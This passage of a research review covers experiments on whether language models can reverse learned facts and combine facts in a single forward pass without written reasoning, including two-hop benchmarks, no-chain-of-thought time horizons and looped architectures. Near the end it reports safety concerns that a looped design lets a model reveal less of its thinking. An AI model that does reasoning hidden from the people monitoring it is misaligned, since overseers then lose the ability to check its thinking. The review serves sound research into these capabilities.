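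Unlike the probes, this experiment provides good evidence that a next-token model can store both directions of a fact in a shared form. But the task was easier than naming a film's director. Everyone in a family had the same middle and last names, so the model only had to find the right first name, and guessing among the plausible relatives would succeed about a third of the time. The researchers do not know whether large pretrained models contain similar structures.

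### Supplying the missing direction or inferring it

Reverse training, masked training and the written inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added to the data all train the model in the missing direction. The model still has to apply what it learned from reversed or incomplete text to an ordinary question, but it has already been trained to go from the film to the name. This training seems to help with the facts it covers and not with new ones. Golovneva and colleagues finetuned their 1.4-billion-parameter models on the invented celebrities, using reversed copies with names intact. The model pretrained on reversed text then named the right person 78.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% for the model given the same computing budget for ordinary pretraining.

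The Identity Bridge is an intermediate case. No training line has Bob as the prompt and Alice as the answer, so the model has to infer that link. One possible explanation is that "Alice's husband" and "Bob" both lead to the name Bob, and the model applies to Bob what it learned about the wife of Alice's husband. But the test covered only couples that had their own identity statements. A developer would need to write such statements for every fact a model might have to reverse.

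The family models needed no extra statements about the facts they were tested on. They learned from other families how the relations fit together and applied that pattern to the test facts. Wang and Sun's left-to-right design also reversed facts without training on reversed copies of them, but it required a specially built network.

Examples in both directions are not enough, since next-token models given thousands of them failed on the code names and on the arbitrary symbols. Strong weight decay plausibly explains part of the difference. It penalizes large weights, so a structure that covers both directions can incur a smaller penalty than a separate entry for each. The Identity Bridge relies on a similar preference for small solutions. The need for strong weight decay may also explain why ordinary training rarely produces the effect. Kim and colleagues' models failed at a weight decay of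 0.1, the value used to finetune Llama and Qwen in the comparison with masked diffusion models.

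## Can a model combine two facts it learned separately?

Models that learn two invented facts from separate documents usually cannot combine them without writing out the step in between. This limit does not depend on the reversal curse. In the question about the city where Daphne Barrington's film premiered, the first hop is from the director to the film and the second is from the film to the city, and neither requires the model to reverse a fact.

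As with reversal, the best evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers chose the facts.

### Invented couples and their birthplaces

Balesni and colleagues invented 693 triplets, each made up of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. To teach the model to combine facts, they trained it on both the single facts and the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?") for 450 of the triplets, with the question answered once with the intermediate step and once with the city alone. For the other 243 triplets, they trained the model only on the single facts and used the two-hop questions as the test. With 30 wordings of each question, the training set had 68,580 question-answer pairs.

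The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and answered most of the test questions when they could write out the steps. When they had to reply with only the city, all four scored at chance, close to 0%. Throughout training, the two open models assigned the correct city about the same low probability as a city taken from a different question. The reversal study had also found no such difference in probability.

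Leaving the written-step examples out of the training data made Llama much worse at answering with written steps. Its direct answers stayed at chance whichever examples the data included.

The first version of the paper, from 2024, was titled *The Two-Hop Curse*. The 2025 revision dropped that name, and its other experiments give good reasons to be cautious about calling the failure general.

### The order of the layers

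One possible cause is that a network processes each token in a fixed sequence of layers. To answer the question about Barrington's film directly, it would have to do the following:

1. At the words "Daphne Barrington's film", one layer retrieves the title.
2. The network passes the title upwards as a pattern of activity.
3. A higher layer uses that pattern to look up the city.

The first lookup must finish before the second begins. If the weights store the title of Barrington's film in layer 20 and its premiere in layer 10, the title becomes available only after layer 10 has run, and the network cannot return to that layer. Writing the title down removes the problem, because the model then processes it as new input, starting from the lowest layer.

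Layer order cannot fully explain the results on invented couples. As Balesni and colleagues point out, if training scattered facts evenly across the layers, about half of the pairs would be in the right order by chance. The models should then have answered about 50% of the questions correctly, or more if they stored some facts in several places.

The researchers also tried to make the model store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only layers 0 to 12 of Llama on the marriages, then only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces, and then every layer on the two-hop examples. They ran this sequence twice to limit forgetting. The loss on the test questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

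Another intervention added a loss that trained one layer of Llama to represent the bridge entity, Hay, while the model read "Russ's spouse". In one version the layer's activity had to predict Hay's name, and in another it had to resemble the vector the model uses when it reads that name. Llama learned to do this for the couples in the two-hop examples but not for the held-out couples, and its direct answers did not improve. The researchers acknowledge that the extra loss also did not train the model to use Hay's name for a further lookup.

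They suspect the problem is that the bridge entity has two roles. Training on the marriage teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, and training on the birthplace teaches it to respond to "Hay" as an input. To answer directly, the model would need its internal representation of "Hay" as an output to also work as an input. Wang and Sun proposed a similar inconsistency as a cause of the reversal curse.

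### Arrangements that worked

Llama gave some correct direct answers when Balesni and colleagues put both facts about a couple in the same training document. It also gave some when they skipped the training and put both facts in the prompt, along with facts about ten other couples.

Accuracy rose above zero in both cases, but a model that guessed at random among the eleven cities in its prompt would be right 9% of the time. If a document mentions Russ and only one city, a model can also learn to associate the two without combining two facts, as the researchers recognize. When they inserted facts about three other couples between the two relevant ones, accuracy fell but remained above chance. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance, though the model still gave the right city a higher probability than a random one. A loose association between Russ and every city in his document could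 also produce that result.

The better evidence for latent reasoning comes from questions that combined an invented fact with a real one. The researchers finetuned Llama on statements such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala" and asked who created Hassan-Virtanen's favorite language or when it was released. No document could have linked Hassan-Virtanen to Scala's creator, because she doesn't exist. They used 17 such datasets of about 20 statements each, on subjects ranging from programming languages to countries of birth.

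Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It got roughly 20% of the two-hop questions right when answering directly. Guessing among the answers for 20 people would give about 5%, or somewhat more where several people share an answer. Llama also assigned clearly higher probabilities to the right answers than to shuffled ones.

So a model of this size can combine facts in a single step, though it often fails to. Balesni and colleagues found the success surprising and could not explain it. They ruled out differences in learning rate, number of training passes and paraphrasing as causes. Experiments on models trained from scratch, where researchers can control how each fact is used in training, suggest an explanation.

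### Learning to combine facts from scratch

In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on 2,000 made-up entities, each with 20 random facts. They used 95% of the facts, which can be called practised facts, to build two-hop examples, with 7.2 examples per fact. The remaining 5%, the isolated facts, appeared in training only on their own.

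The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. By then it could correctly answer at most 9.2% of new questions that combined practised facts, compared with 0.05% for a random guess among the entities. When the researchers kept training it, accuracy on these questions became nearly perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Generalization that comes long after a network has memorized its training data is called grokking. On questions that combined isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

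A count of what the network has to store helps explain the delay. For every practised fact, a network that memorizes everything stores the fact itself and 7.2 two-hop answers:

memorizing: 1 + 7.2 = 8.2 items per fact
combining: at most 2 items per fact

The combining network needs up to two items because it keeps one copy of the fact in its lower layers for the first hop and another in its upper layers for the second. Networks learn the memorizing solution sooner, but weight decay and other pressures towards simplicity eventually favour the smaller one. This account predicts that more two-hop examples per fact should speed up the change to combining, and they did. With 18 examples per fact, the network reached 96.7% before it had finished fitting its training data. Stronger weight decay also made the change happen sooner, but enlarging the dataset without changing the ratio had no such effect.

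The same account explains the failure on isolated facts. By layer 5 the network had formed the right bridge entity even for these questions, but the layers above held no copy of the fact it needed next, because nothing in training had required one there.

Wang and colleagues also trained networks to compare two entities, for example by age. Comparison still requires two facts, but the network can look both up at the same time in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each. On this task the networks did generalize to isolated facts, again after very long training. This supports the explanation based on layers, because only the first task requires the network to look up the facts in sequence.

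Balesni and colleagues' finetuning had few of the conditions that help a model combine facts. Each bridge entity appeared in only one two-hop fact, and the open models were trained for a single pass over the data, without weight decay. But even ideal conditions might not have helped, because the held-out couples were isolated facts, which Wang and colleagues' network never learned to combine.

### The cost of longer chains

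Models need far more training to answer questions with more hops. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on 500 invented people with 20 relations each, together with questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" They then tested the models on new questions with the same number of hops. A random guess among the 100 possible answers would be right 1% of the time.

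| Hops | Training questions needed | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% |

The rise comes mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations, which is 20 × 20 for two hops and 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 for four. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two positions of a four-hop question, 20,000 training questions were enough. Teaching the model shorter chains before longer ones also reduced the need for more training questions, but did not eliminate it.

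The trained network found each intermediate person in a higher layer than the one before. Yao and colleagues argue from a theoretical bound that this kind of solution needs more layers for every extra hop. A model that writes out the steps doesn't need the extra layers, because it can use all its layers again for each step.

### One copy of each fact or two

If a model needs a second copy of facts to combine them directly, that copy should take up room in the network. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer stores up to about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. The researchers trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on two-hop questions about invented people, and checked which way of answering would fit that limit.

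For illustration, take 10,000 people who each have 17 relations to others. Identifying one person out of 10,000 takes log₂(10,000), or about 13.3 bits, so storing each relation once takes 10,000 × 17 × 13.3 bits. That is about 2.3 million bits, or 1.1 million parameters. The alternatives take more:

| How the model answers | Parameters needed | New questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| It uses one copy of the facts twice | 1.1 million | Any that combine facts it has stored |
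| It has one copy for first hops and another for second hops | 2.3 million | Those whose facts each served in the same position in training |
| It memorizes every two-hop answer | 19 million | None |

The models' capacity best matched the use of two copies when they answered directly, and one copy when they wrote out the intermediate person. The researchers also held out particular people, relations and facts from the two-hop questions in seven ways, and the models' successes and failures again indicated two copies. They caution that the capacity evidence is not conclusive, because it assumes the limit of 2 bits and covers a narrow range of sizes. In the researchers' own tests on single facts, the models reached only about 1.6 bits.

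Storing a separate copy of a fact for each position is inefficient, and a model that learns the fact in one position may not be able to use it in the other.

### Practice in the second hop

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, tested isolated facts in the first and second hops separately. After long training, their networks could use an isolated fact for the first hop if the second-hop fact was practised. They never learned to combine a practised first-hop fact with an isolated second-hop fact.

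The researchers then took some practised facts and removed them only from the second hop of the training examples. The networks failed on new questions that needed those facts in the second hop, although they could still use them in the first. Networks trained only on two-hop examples, without the single facts stated separately, still learned to answer new combinations, but they took longer than networks that saw both.

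The networks could form the bridge entity and still fail to answer the question. At one stage of training, they could not yet answer questions that needed an isolated fact for the first hop. But Ye and colleagues could read the right bridge entity from the networks' internal activity in 81% to 99% of those cases, depending on the method, where chance would be close to zero. The networks began to answer these questions later, when the internal patterns for the same entity became similar regardless of which fact led to it.

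Johnston and colleagues also found that models needed practice with a fact in the second hop, but their results are less favourable because their models needed it in the first hop too. The studies differ in data, model size and length of training, and it is unclear which difference matters.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, explain why training on a single fact doesn't prepare a network's upper layers to use it. When the network learns that the film premiered in Lisbon, its lower layers can find "Lisbon" from the words of the question, and the upper layers only have to turn the resulting internal pattern into a word. In a two-hop question, the upper layers receive a pattern for the film and must look up the city, which they haven't been trained to do for this fact.

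To test this, the researchers measured how well a linear formula could predict a network's final state from its state at layer 5. The fit was nearly perfect for single facts, as expected if the upper layers only convert an answer that is already there, but much worse for two-hop questions. The researchers also trained just the upper layers further on isolated facts, presented as internal patterns instead of words. This substantially improved answers to questions that used those facts in the second hop, even though the extra training included no two-hop questions.

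Their explanation also suggests why forcing facts into the right layers did not help Llama combine them. Balesni and colleagues trained layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces using questions that named the spouse in words. Those layers may have stored the facts without learning to retrieve them from the model's internal pattern for the spouse.

### Practice with some people does not help with others

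Most of these networks read short strings of symbols, but Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) used ordinary sentences in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies of 100,000 imaginary people by giving each person a friend and an enemy, which allows questions such as when someone's friend was born. All the biographies were in the pretraining data, but only one group of people also appeared in text that combined two facts. The researchers tried several kinds of this text, then finetuned the models on two-hop questions about some members of that group.

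These are the results for GPT-2 on people whose two-hop questions were not in the finetuning data. Chance is 1% to 2%.

| Combined text in pretraining | People who appeared in combined text | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| None, only single facts in a second format | 1% | 1% |
| Sentences that name the friend or enemy in between | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave out the person in between | 54% | 1% |
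| Both kinds, as sentences and as structured records | 76% | 1% |

The model trained only on single facts recalled 97% of them for both groups, so missing knowledge cannot explain its failure to combine them. Some of the added text reduced recall for people outside the combined text, but their recall was still 82% with the mixture in the last row.

Training on sentences that named the intermediate person did not help on its own. A model that has just read the friend's name can predict the birthday from that name, so it gets no practice identifying the friend internally. Written reasoning in training data may therefore do little to teach a model to reason without writing out the steps. Balesni and colleagues' examples also suggest this.

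Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if that person appeared in training text that combined such facts. Their experiment doesn't show which of the two hops requires this exposure, because people left out of the combined text had friends and enemies only among themselves, so the model had practised neither hop for them. They also found no improvement on questions about these people as models grew from 124 million to 774 million parameters. That range is too narrow to support their view that scale would make no difference, although a larger model would lack the same practice.

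### Changing the data or the network

An ordinary transformer can combine isolated facts if the training data presents them in a suitable form. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, repeated the single facts with a meaningless placeholder token added, which moved each fact to the position that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. The network eventually answered all the questions about isolated facts correctly, compared with almost none under ordinary training. With 200 entities, a random guess would be right 0.5% of the time.

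Three further runs showed what this success required. When only the isolated facts appeared in the new form, the network failed. It had to see practised facts in that form too, presumably to learn that the new form and the two-hop questions require the same lookup. When only some of the isolated facts appeared in the new form, it answered only some of the questions. Without any two-hop examples, it could not combine even the practised facts.

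This result rules out a strict limit on what standard transformers can do. It is harder to apply to ordinary text, where a fact has no fixed position to move to. Venuto and Venuto also tried the Identity Bridge approach without two-hop examples, but the model did not combine facts in their setting.

Another remedy is to run the same layers twice. In such a looped transformer, both passes can use the same stored facts, so one copy of each fact should be enough. Zhang and colleagues shared weights between the bottom four and top four layers of their network, and it then generalized to isolated facts in either hop. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports weaker results from a plain looped network. That network combined facts, but imperfectly on kinds of question it had not been trained on, even though the bridge entity was available before the second pass. The paper suggests that the entity also needs to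 be in a form closer to an input token's.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, question whether any of these results would hold under the training that language models receive. Controlled studies of this kind usually train a network to predict only the answer, whereas a language model learns to predict every token. After "the mother of Ann's", for example, the next word might be "birthplace" or "employer". Training then pushes the network's internal state towards such words and away from the mother's name, the bridge entity.

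The researchers compared training only on answers with training on every token, using an artificial language with two separate sets of 500 entities. The two-hop training examples covered one set, and the test used the other. Random guessing among 500 entities would be right 0.2% of the time. A standard transformer, a plain looped one and the DiscoLoop design never exceeded 1.2% under either kind of training. They then built a looped network that passes the bridge entity to the second pass as if it were an input token. One version scored 99% to 100% at its best when trained only on answers, but 0% when trained on every token.

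Another version formed the bridge entity in a separate stream of activity that did not have to predict the next word. When trained on every token, it reached an average accuracy of 78% over six runs, but accuracy later fell, and the runs ended between 14% and 86%. During the decline, the network could still recall both facts, and the errors came from the second hop. Next-token training can therefore weaken the ability to combine facts without removing the facts. These networks had about 3.4 million parameters, so the size of the effect in a large model is unknown.

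### Two hops within a short prompt

Models may also fail when the prompt states both facts, so storage cannot be the only difficulty. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, Allen-Zhu (2025) pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 to 2 trillion tokens of web text. In one test, a seven-sentence prompt gave the birth years of three people, then stated that each of three others was born in the same year as one of them, without repeating the year. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group.

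Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, and every other model was within 5 points of chance. With 500 tokens of unrelated text mixed in, the larger transformers lost most of their advantage. When a short prompt stated the year directly, the same models answered 99% to 100% of questions correctly, compared with 20% for chance.

This test shows that general pretraining on this scale barely teaches a model to do two lookups in sequence. It doesn't show whether a model could combine two facts it had learned, because it requires no recall from the weights. Allen-Zhu tested the models before any training for reasoning or conversation, and thinks larger models trained on more data may well do better. Llama-3.1-8B, for comparison, was trained on about 15 times as many tokens. Allen-Zhu recommends putting simple two-hop examples into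 pretraining data early, because a skill missing at the end of pretraining can be hard to add later.

### Which facts a model can combine

Accurate recall of a fact is weak evidence that a model can combine it with another. In the experiments on separately learned facts, whether training had already used the fact in a second hop, or at least presented it in a form the second hop could use, mattered more. Mehri and Schütze's inert facts, which a model can recall but not build on, are a similar case outside two-hop questions.

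This may explain why Llama could sometimes name the creator of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite language. Llama needed the invented fact only for the first hop, where Ye and colleagues found that isolated facts can work. The fact about Scala's creator came from pretraining, and web text may well have used it in sentences that refer to the language indirectly. Scala is also a familiar entity that the model has read and predicted in many contexts, whereas Hay appeared only as Russ's spouse and as a person born in Showing. The experiment cannot separate the effects of practice with the particular fact from those of familiarity with the entity.

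Reversing the arrangement would help distinguish the two explanations. Researchers could teach a large model a new fact about a familiar entity, such as an invented award for Scala, and then ask about it through a real fact, for example by asking which award went to the language that Martin Odersky created. If familiarity with Scala is enough, the model should sometimes answer directly. If each fact needs its own practice in the second hop, the model should fail until it has seen the award used that way, even if it can recall the award when asked about Scala by name.

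## How much better have newer models become at combining facts without written steps?

Released models have become much better at combining facts without written steps, at least when the facts come from pretraining. On one set of two-hop questions, GPT-4 answered about one in ten correctly and Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered six in ten. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered some questions that need four or more steps in sequence.

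Early studies of this ability found failures. In 2023, Press and colleagues introduced the term "compositionality gap" for the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong although it can answer both component questions. Yang and colleagues found similar failures in 2024. Balesni and colleagues, who review this work, give the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" The answer is Yoko Ono, and the bridge entity, which connects the two facts, is John Lennon.

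A model could also answer that question correctly without retrieving Lennon, because many texts mention both "Imagine" and Yoko Ono and it could have learned to associate the two. Yang and colleagues pointed out such shortcuts. Rising scores are good evidence of latent reasoning only if the questions make shortcuts unlikely to work.

### Questions that are hard to guess

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built such questions and published the results in January 2026. Each chain starts with a question whose answer is a number, such as an element's atomic number or the age at which someone died. The next hop uses that number to pick out an unrelated fact. In one two-hop question, the model must name the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. A third hop might be to give the day of the month on which the winner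 was born.

Hardly any text connects rubidium with a laureate, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the combined answer. Greenblatt used templates with many possible answers, so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The dataset also avoids phrases like "the 17th US president", which appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a model may treat it as another name for him, removing one of the hops.

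The models had to give the answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model was at or near chance. Progress was also uneven, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

Missing knowledge cannot explain most of Opus 4.5's errors. The model answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the combined questions when it could reason in writing first. GPT-4, an older model, may have known fewer of the facts, so the table probably overstates how much models have improved at combining facts since 2023.

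The choice of facts also made a large difference. On a subset of two-hop questions that Greenblatt expected to involve better-known facts, Opus 4 scored 52% and Gemini 3 Pro 53%, so Gemini's large lead on the full set disappeared. The subset left out award winners, and Greenblatt tentatively explains the change by suggesting that Gemini is much better at recalling them. If so, Gemini led on the full set largely because it recalled single facts more easily, not because it was better at linking them.

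Gemini's scores may also be too high because of reasoning that Greenblatt couldn't see. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt started its reply for it and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. But the service that relayed the replies might have left out some of the reasoning. Greenblatt estimated a little under a 10% chance that a problem like this greatly inflated the scores. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against such a problem, because hidden written steps should have helped there as well.

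### Extra tokens without extra information

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include gains from filler tokens, which are extra tokens that contain no information about the problem. Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This raised Opus 4's two-hop accuracy from 17% to 31% and Gemini's from 46% to 60%. Gemini's three-hop accuracy rose from 18% to 34%. Repeating the question several times had a similar effect.

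Filler gives a network more positions to compute at but, unlike a written step, doesn't feed the bridge entity back into the lowest layers. It may help by giving the network several chances to finish the first lookup early enough to do the second, though Greenblatt's experiment did not test why filler helps.

Models did much better when the prompt supplied the facts. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a table for each hop that listed every possible fact, and repeated the tables and the question. The model answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. The task requires only matching entries, as Greenblatt notes, but the 8-billion-parameter models that Allen-Zhu tested could barely manage two lookups within a short prompt. Much of Opus 4.5's remaining difficulty therefore seems to lie in retrieving facts from its weights in sequence.

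### A prediction from 2023

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would still struggle to combine facts without a chain of thought. Gao turned the prediction into two questions on Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet on outcomes. The easier one was whether a model could, by 2026, add the atomic number of uranium to the mathematician Leonhard Euler's age at death. The harder one was whether a model could name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube.

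By the end of 2025, models could answer both questions. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the right sum in all 128 attempts. Gemini named the right element 80% of the time with filler tokens and 20% without, while Opus 4.5 failed in all 128 attempts. Greenblatt concluded that Gao's prediction was wrong. The result is less clear-cut on the harder question, about the element. Greenblatt put worked examples in the prompt to stop Gemini from reasoning, and Gao's terms probably did not allow them. A longer opening for Gemini's reply also worked.

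Greenblatt then wrote many more questions of both kinds:

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled numbers | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two recalled numbers and name the element with that atomic number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The second task adds only one step, naming an element from its atomic number, which is easy by itself. But the network cannot begin that step until it has computed the sum, whereas it can look up the two original numbers at the same time. Wang and colleagues likewise found that small networks generalized more easily when comparing two entities than when following a chain from one fact to the next.

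Models were better at adding the answers to several questions than at following a chain with the same number of hops, which confirms that recalling several facts is not the main obstacle. Greenblatt had expected an even larger difference. When Gemini had to recall and add six numbers, its total was within 10 of the correct one about 75% of the time. The median correct total was 288.

### How long would the task take a person?

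Ability without written steps can also be expressed as a time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model gets right half the time. To estimate it, researchers fit a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · ln t + b)))

Here t is the time a person would need, and a and b are the fitted parameters. The value of a is normally negative, because models do worse on longer tasks. The horizon is the value of t at which P is one half.

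For mathematics alone, *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimated that Opus 4.5 has a time horizon of 3.5 minutes without chain of thought (CoT), with a doubling time of nine months.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff describe Think Fast, a broader study in which they and their colleagues tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They measured how long people took on some tasks and had Claude Opus 4.7 estimate the time for others. Without written steps, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about three minutes, measured by how long the tasks take people. The horizon doubled about every 373 days across the whole period, and the team projected that it would reach 7 minutes by 2028 and about 25 by 2030.

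These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's horizon runs from under one minute to about an hour, and the interval for the doubling time runs from 167 to 691 days. The benchmarks also include questions of plain recall, so a rising horizon partly reflects growing knowledge. Ward and colleagues contrast their trend with an estimated doubling time of 182 days for software tasks on which models could reason in writing. They attribute most of the progress since GPT-4 to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning before the first word of the answer.

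GPT-6 Astra exceeded the projection within months. In September 2026, members of the same team ran it on 37 of the benchmarks and published *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*. It scored at least 98% on ten of them, which left too few hard tasks to show where its success rate falls to one half. The estimate depended heavily on how they dealt with this problem:

| Short-answer tasks in the fit | Estimated horizon |
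|---|---|
| All 31 benchmarks | 2.5 hours |
| All 31, plus ten imaginary ones lasting 2 to 96 hours, with Astra's score assumed to be 0% | 19 minutes |
| Only those where Astra's results still varied between questions | 9 minutes |

The first fit has an almost flat curve, with a = −0.28. Under this fit, Astra completes one-minute tasks 80% of the time and 2.5-hour tasks 50% of the time. Because the slope is so shallow, a few more results could move the estimate by hours. The team thinks the horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from mathematics alone.

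A commenter objected to the imaginary benchmarks because nothing in the data showed that Astra would score zero on two-hour tasks, and its actual results suggested it might get about half of them right. The commenter preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, but that if it had one, it would probably be longer than eight minutes. This reading is safer because the upper end of the team's range depends on scores that nobody measured.

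The benchmark scores are firmer evidence of improvement. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with the largest gains on tasks that require several dependent steps. It scored 100% on causal reasoning, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5, and 92% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual pattern puzzles on which GPT-5.5 scored 28%. On a task that required following a chain of up to ten lookups, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 scored 63%. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 24% of the crossword clues.

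The team used a different prompt for Astra, telling it to give the answer as its first token, which might explain a little of the difference. Adding filler tokens (the numbers from 1 to 500) still raised Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%.

### Longer chains of recalled facts

A separate test that month focused more directly on recalled facts. A researcher suspected that Astra had seen the benchmark problems in training, so they wrote 24 new prompts, mostly multi-hop questions, and gave them to Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The system reported no reasoning tokens for any answer.

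One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. In the shortest version, the inventor is the one whose name Belgrade's airport bears. The longer versions replace Belgrade with a description:

| Starting point of the question | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The national capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
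| The national capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same capital, with Ulm described as Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

The researcher put Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when at least one of the facts is fairly obscure, and Sol's at two or three. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Neither model could decode a short enciphered message from one worked example, so the improvement did not extend to every task with many steps.

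Each percentage comes from asking a single question 20 or 50 times, so it shows how reliably Astra answers that question, not what share of questions of that length it could answer. The questions also leave more room for guessing than Greenblatt's, because most surnames have between four and a dozen letters, so only a few elements are plausible. A lucky guess repeated 20 times would look like perfect accuracy. Accuracy fell steadily as the researcher added steps, so guessing is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but a larger set of questions would give a much better estimate of the limit.

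### Running the same layers again

Part of Astra's improvement may come from its design. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes the technique as a looped transformer, or recurrent depth, which OpenAI used for part of the network.

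Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open looped model released in July 2026, has 22 layers and runs through them twice for each token. Its computation is as deep as that of an ordinary 44-layer network, but it stores only 22 layers of weights.

On a two-hop question, the second pass can return to a layer that has already run, so the order in which the layers store the two facts should matter much less. *DiscoLoop* therefore uses one pass for each hop.

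Other experiments suggest that more passes allow longer chains. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trained looped networks from scratch and found that they could combine facts in ways that are hard for ordinary transformers. As in Wang and colleagues' work, the networks memorized first and generalized later. Extra passes at test time let them handle deeper chains, but what the paper calls "latent overthinking" limited the benefit on the most complex questions.

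Looping does not seem to help a network store more facts. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) found that looped models were better at using what they had learned but could not hold more knowledge. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, extra passes through the loop clearly improved scores in subjects that rely on reasoning but did little in those that rely on knowledge.

Looping's contribution to Astra's results is uncertain. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers also said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's written reasoning legible. A factor of two seems small next to the gap between Astra and Sol on the Danube question. The researcher who wrote that question suggests that even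 one return to the early layers may be very valuable, because it gives the network another chance to retrieve a fact. The return also carries forward a full internal state, which can hold far more than a single written token.

This is plausible and fits the experiments on small networks. But Astra and Sol probably differ in training data and methods as well as in design, and Gemini 3 Pro's gains over GPT-4 came before Astra existed. A fair test would be to train two large models the same way, one looped and one not, and compare them on the same chains of facts.

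### Familiar facts and new ones

All these gains concern facts that appeared in the pretraining data, usually many times and in many settings. Travel guides, news stories and biographies mention Belgrade's airport, for example. This variety can give a model practice in reaching a fact from different starting points, but models did not get that practice with the invented couples. Higher scores on questions about atomic numbers and Nobel laureates don't show that newer models would be better at combining two new facts, each stated in one document.

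These tests also don't require any fact in an order known to be missing from the training data. Some of Greenblatt's hops go from an atomic number to an element and others from an element to its atomic number, but periodic tables and encyclopedia articles give these facts in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately. Looping would not supply a missing direction by itself, because a second pass through the layers can only use links formed in training.

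The tests also measure what a model works out after reading a question, rather than what it concludes while learning the facts. Suppose Astra trained on one document about Barrington's film and another about the film's premiere in Lisbon, and could then name the city when asked about Barrington. It might have combined the facts only because the question mentioned her and asked for a place. If it had drawn the conclusion during training, a question about directors with a connection to Lisbon should also make her name more probable. Success on the first question would be no evidence of success on the second, which starts from the city and reverses the order of both facts.

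## Do larger models learn more from the meaning of their training text?

Larger models seem to generalize more from the meaning of a training text, but nobody has shown that size helps a model use a new fact in the opposite order from the one it was trained on. Grosse and colleagues found both patterns in the same four models, which had between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. Their study provides some of the clearest evidence that the more abstract generalization that comes with scale has limits.

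### Estimating what one text changes

The direct way to find out what a text contributes to a model is to train the model again with an extra copy of it and compare the results. That costs far too much for a large model, so Grosse and colleagues estimated the result with influence functions, a method from statistics:

1. Choose a query, made up of a prompt and a completion, and take the log-probability of the completion.
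2. Compute how this log-probability would respond to a small change in each weight.
3. Compute the slope of the training text's loss for each weight, which gives the direction in which training on the text would push that weight.
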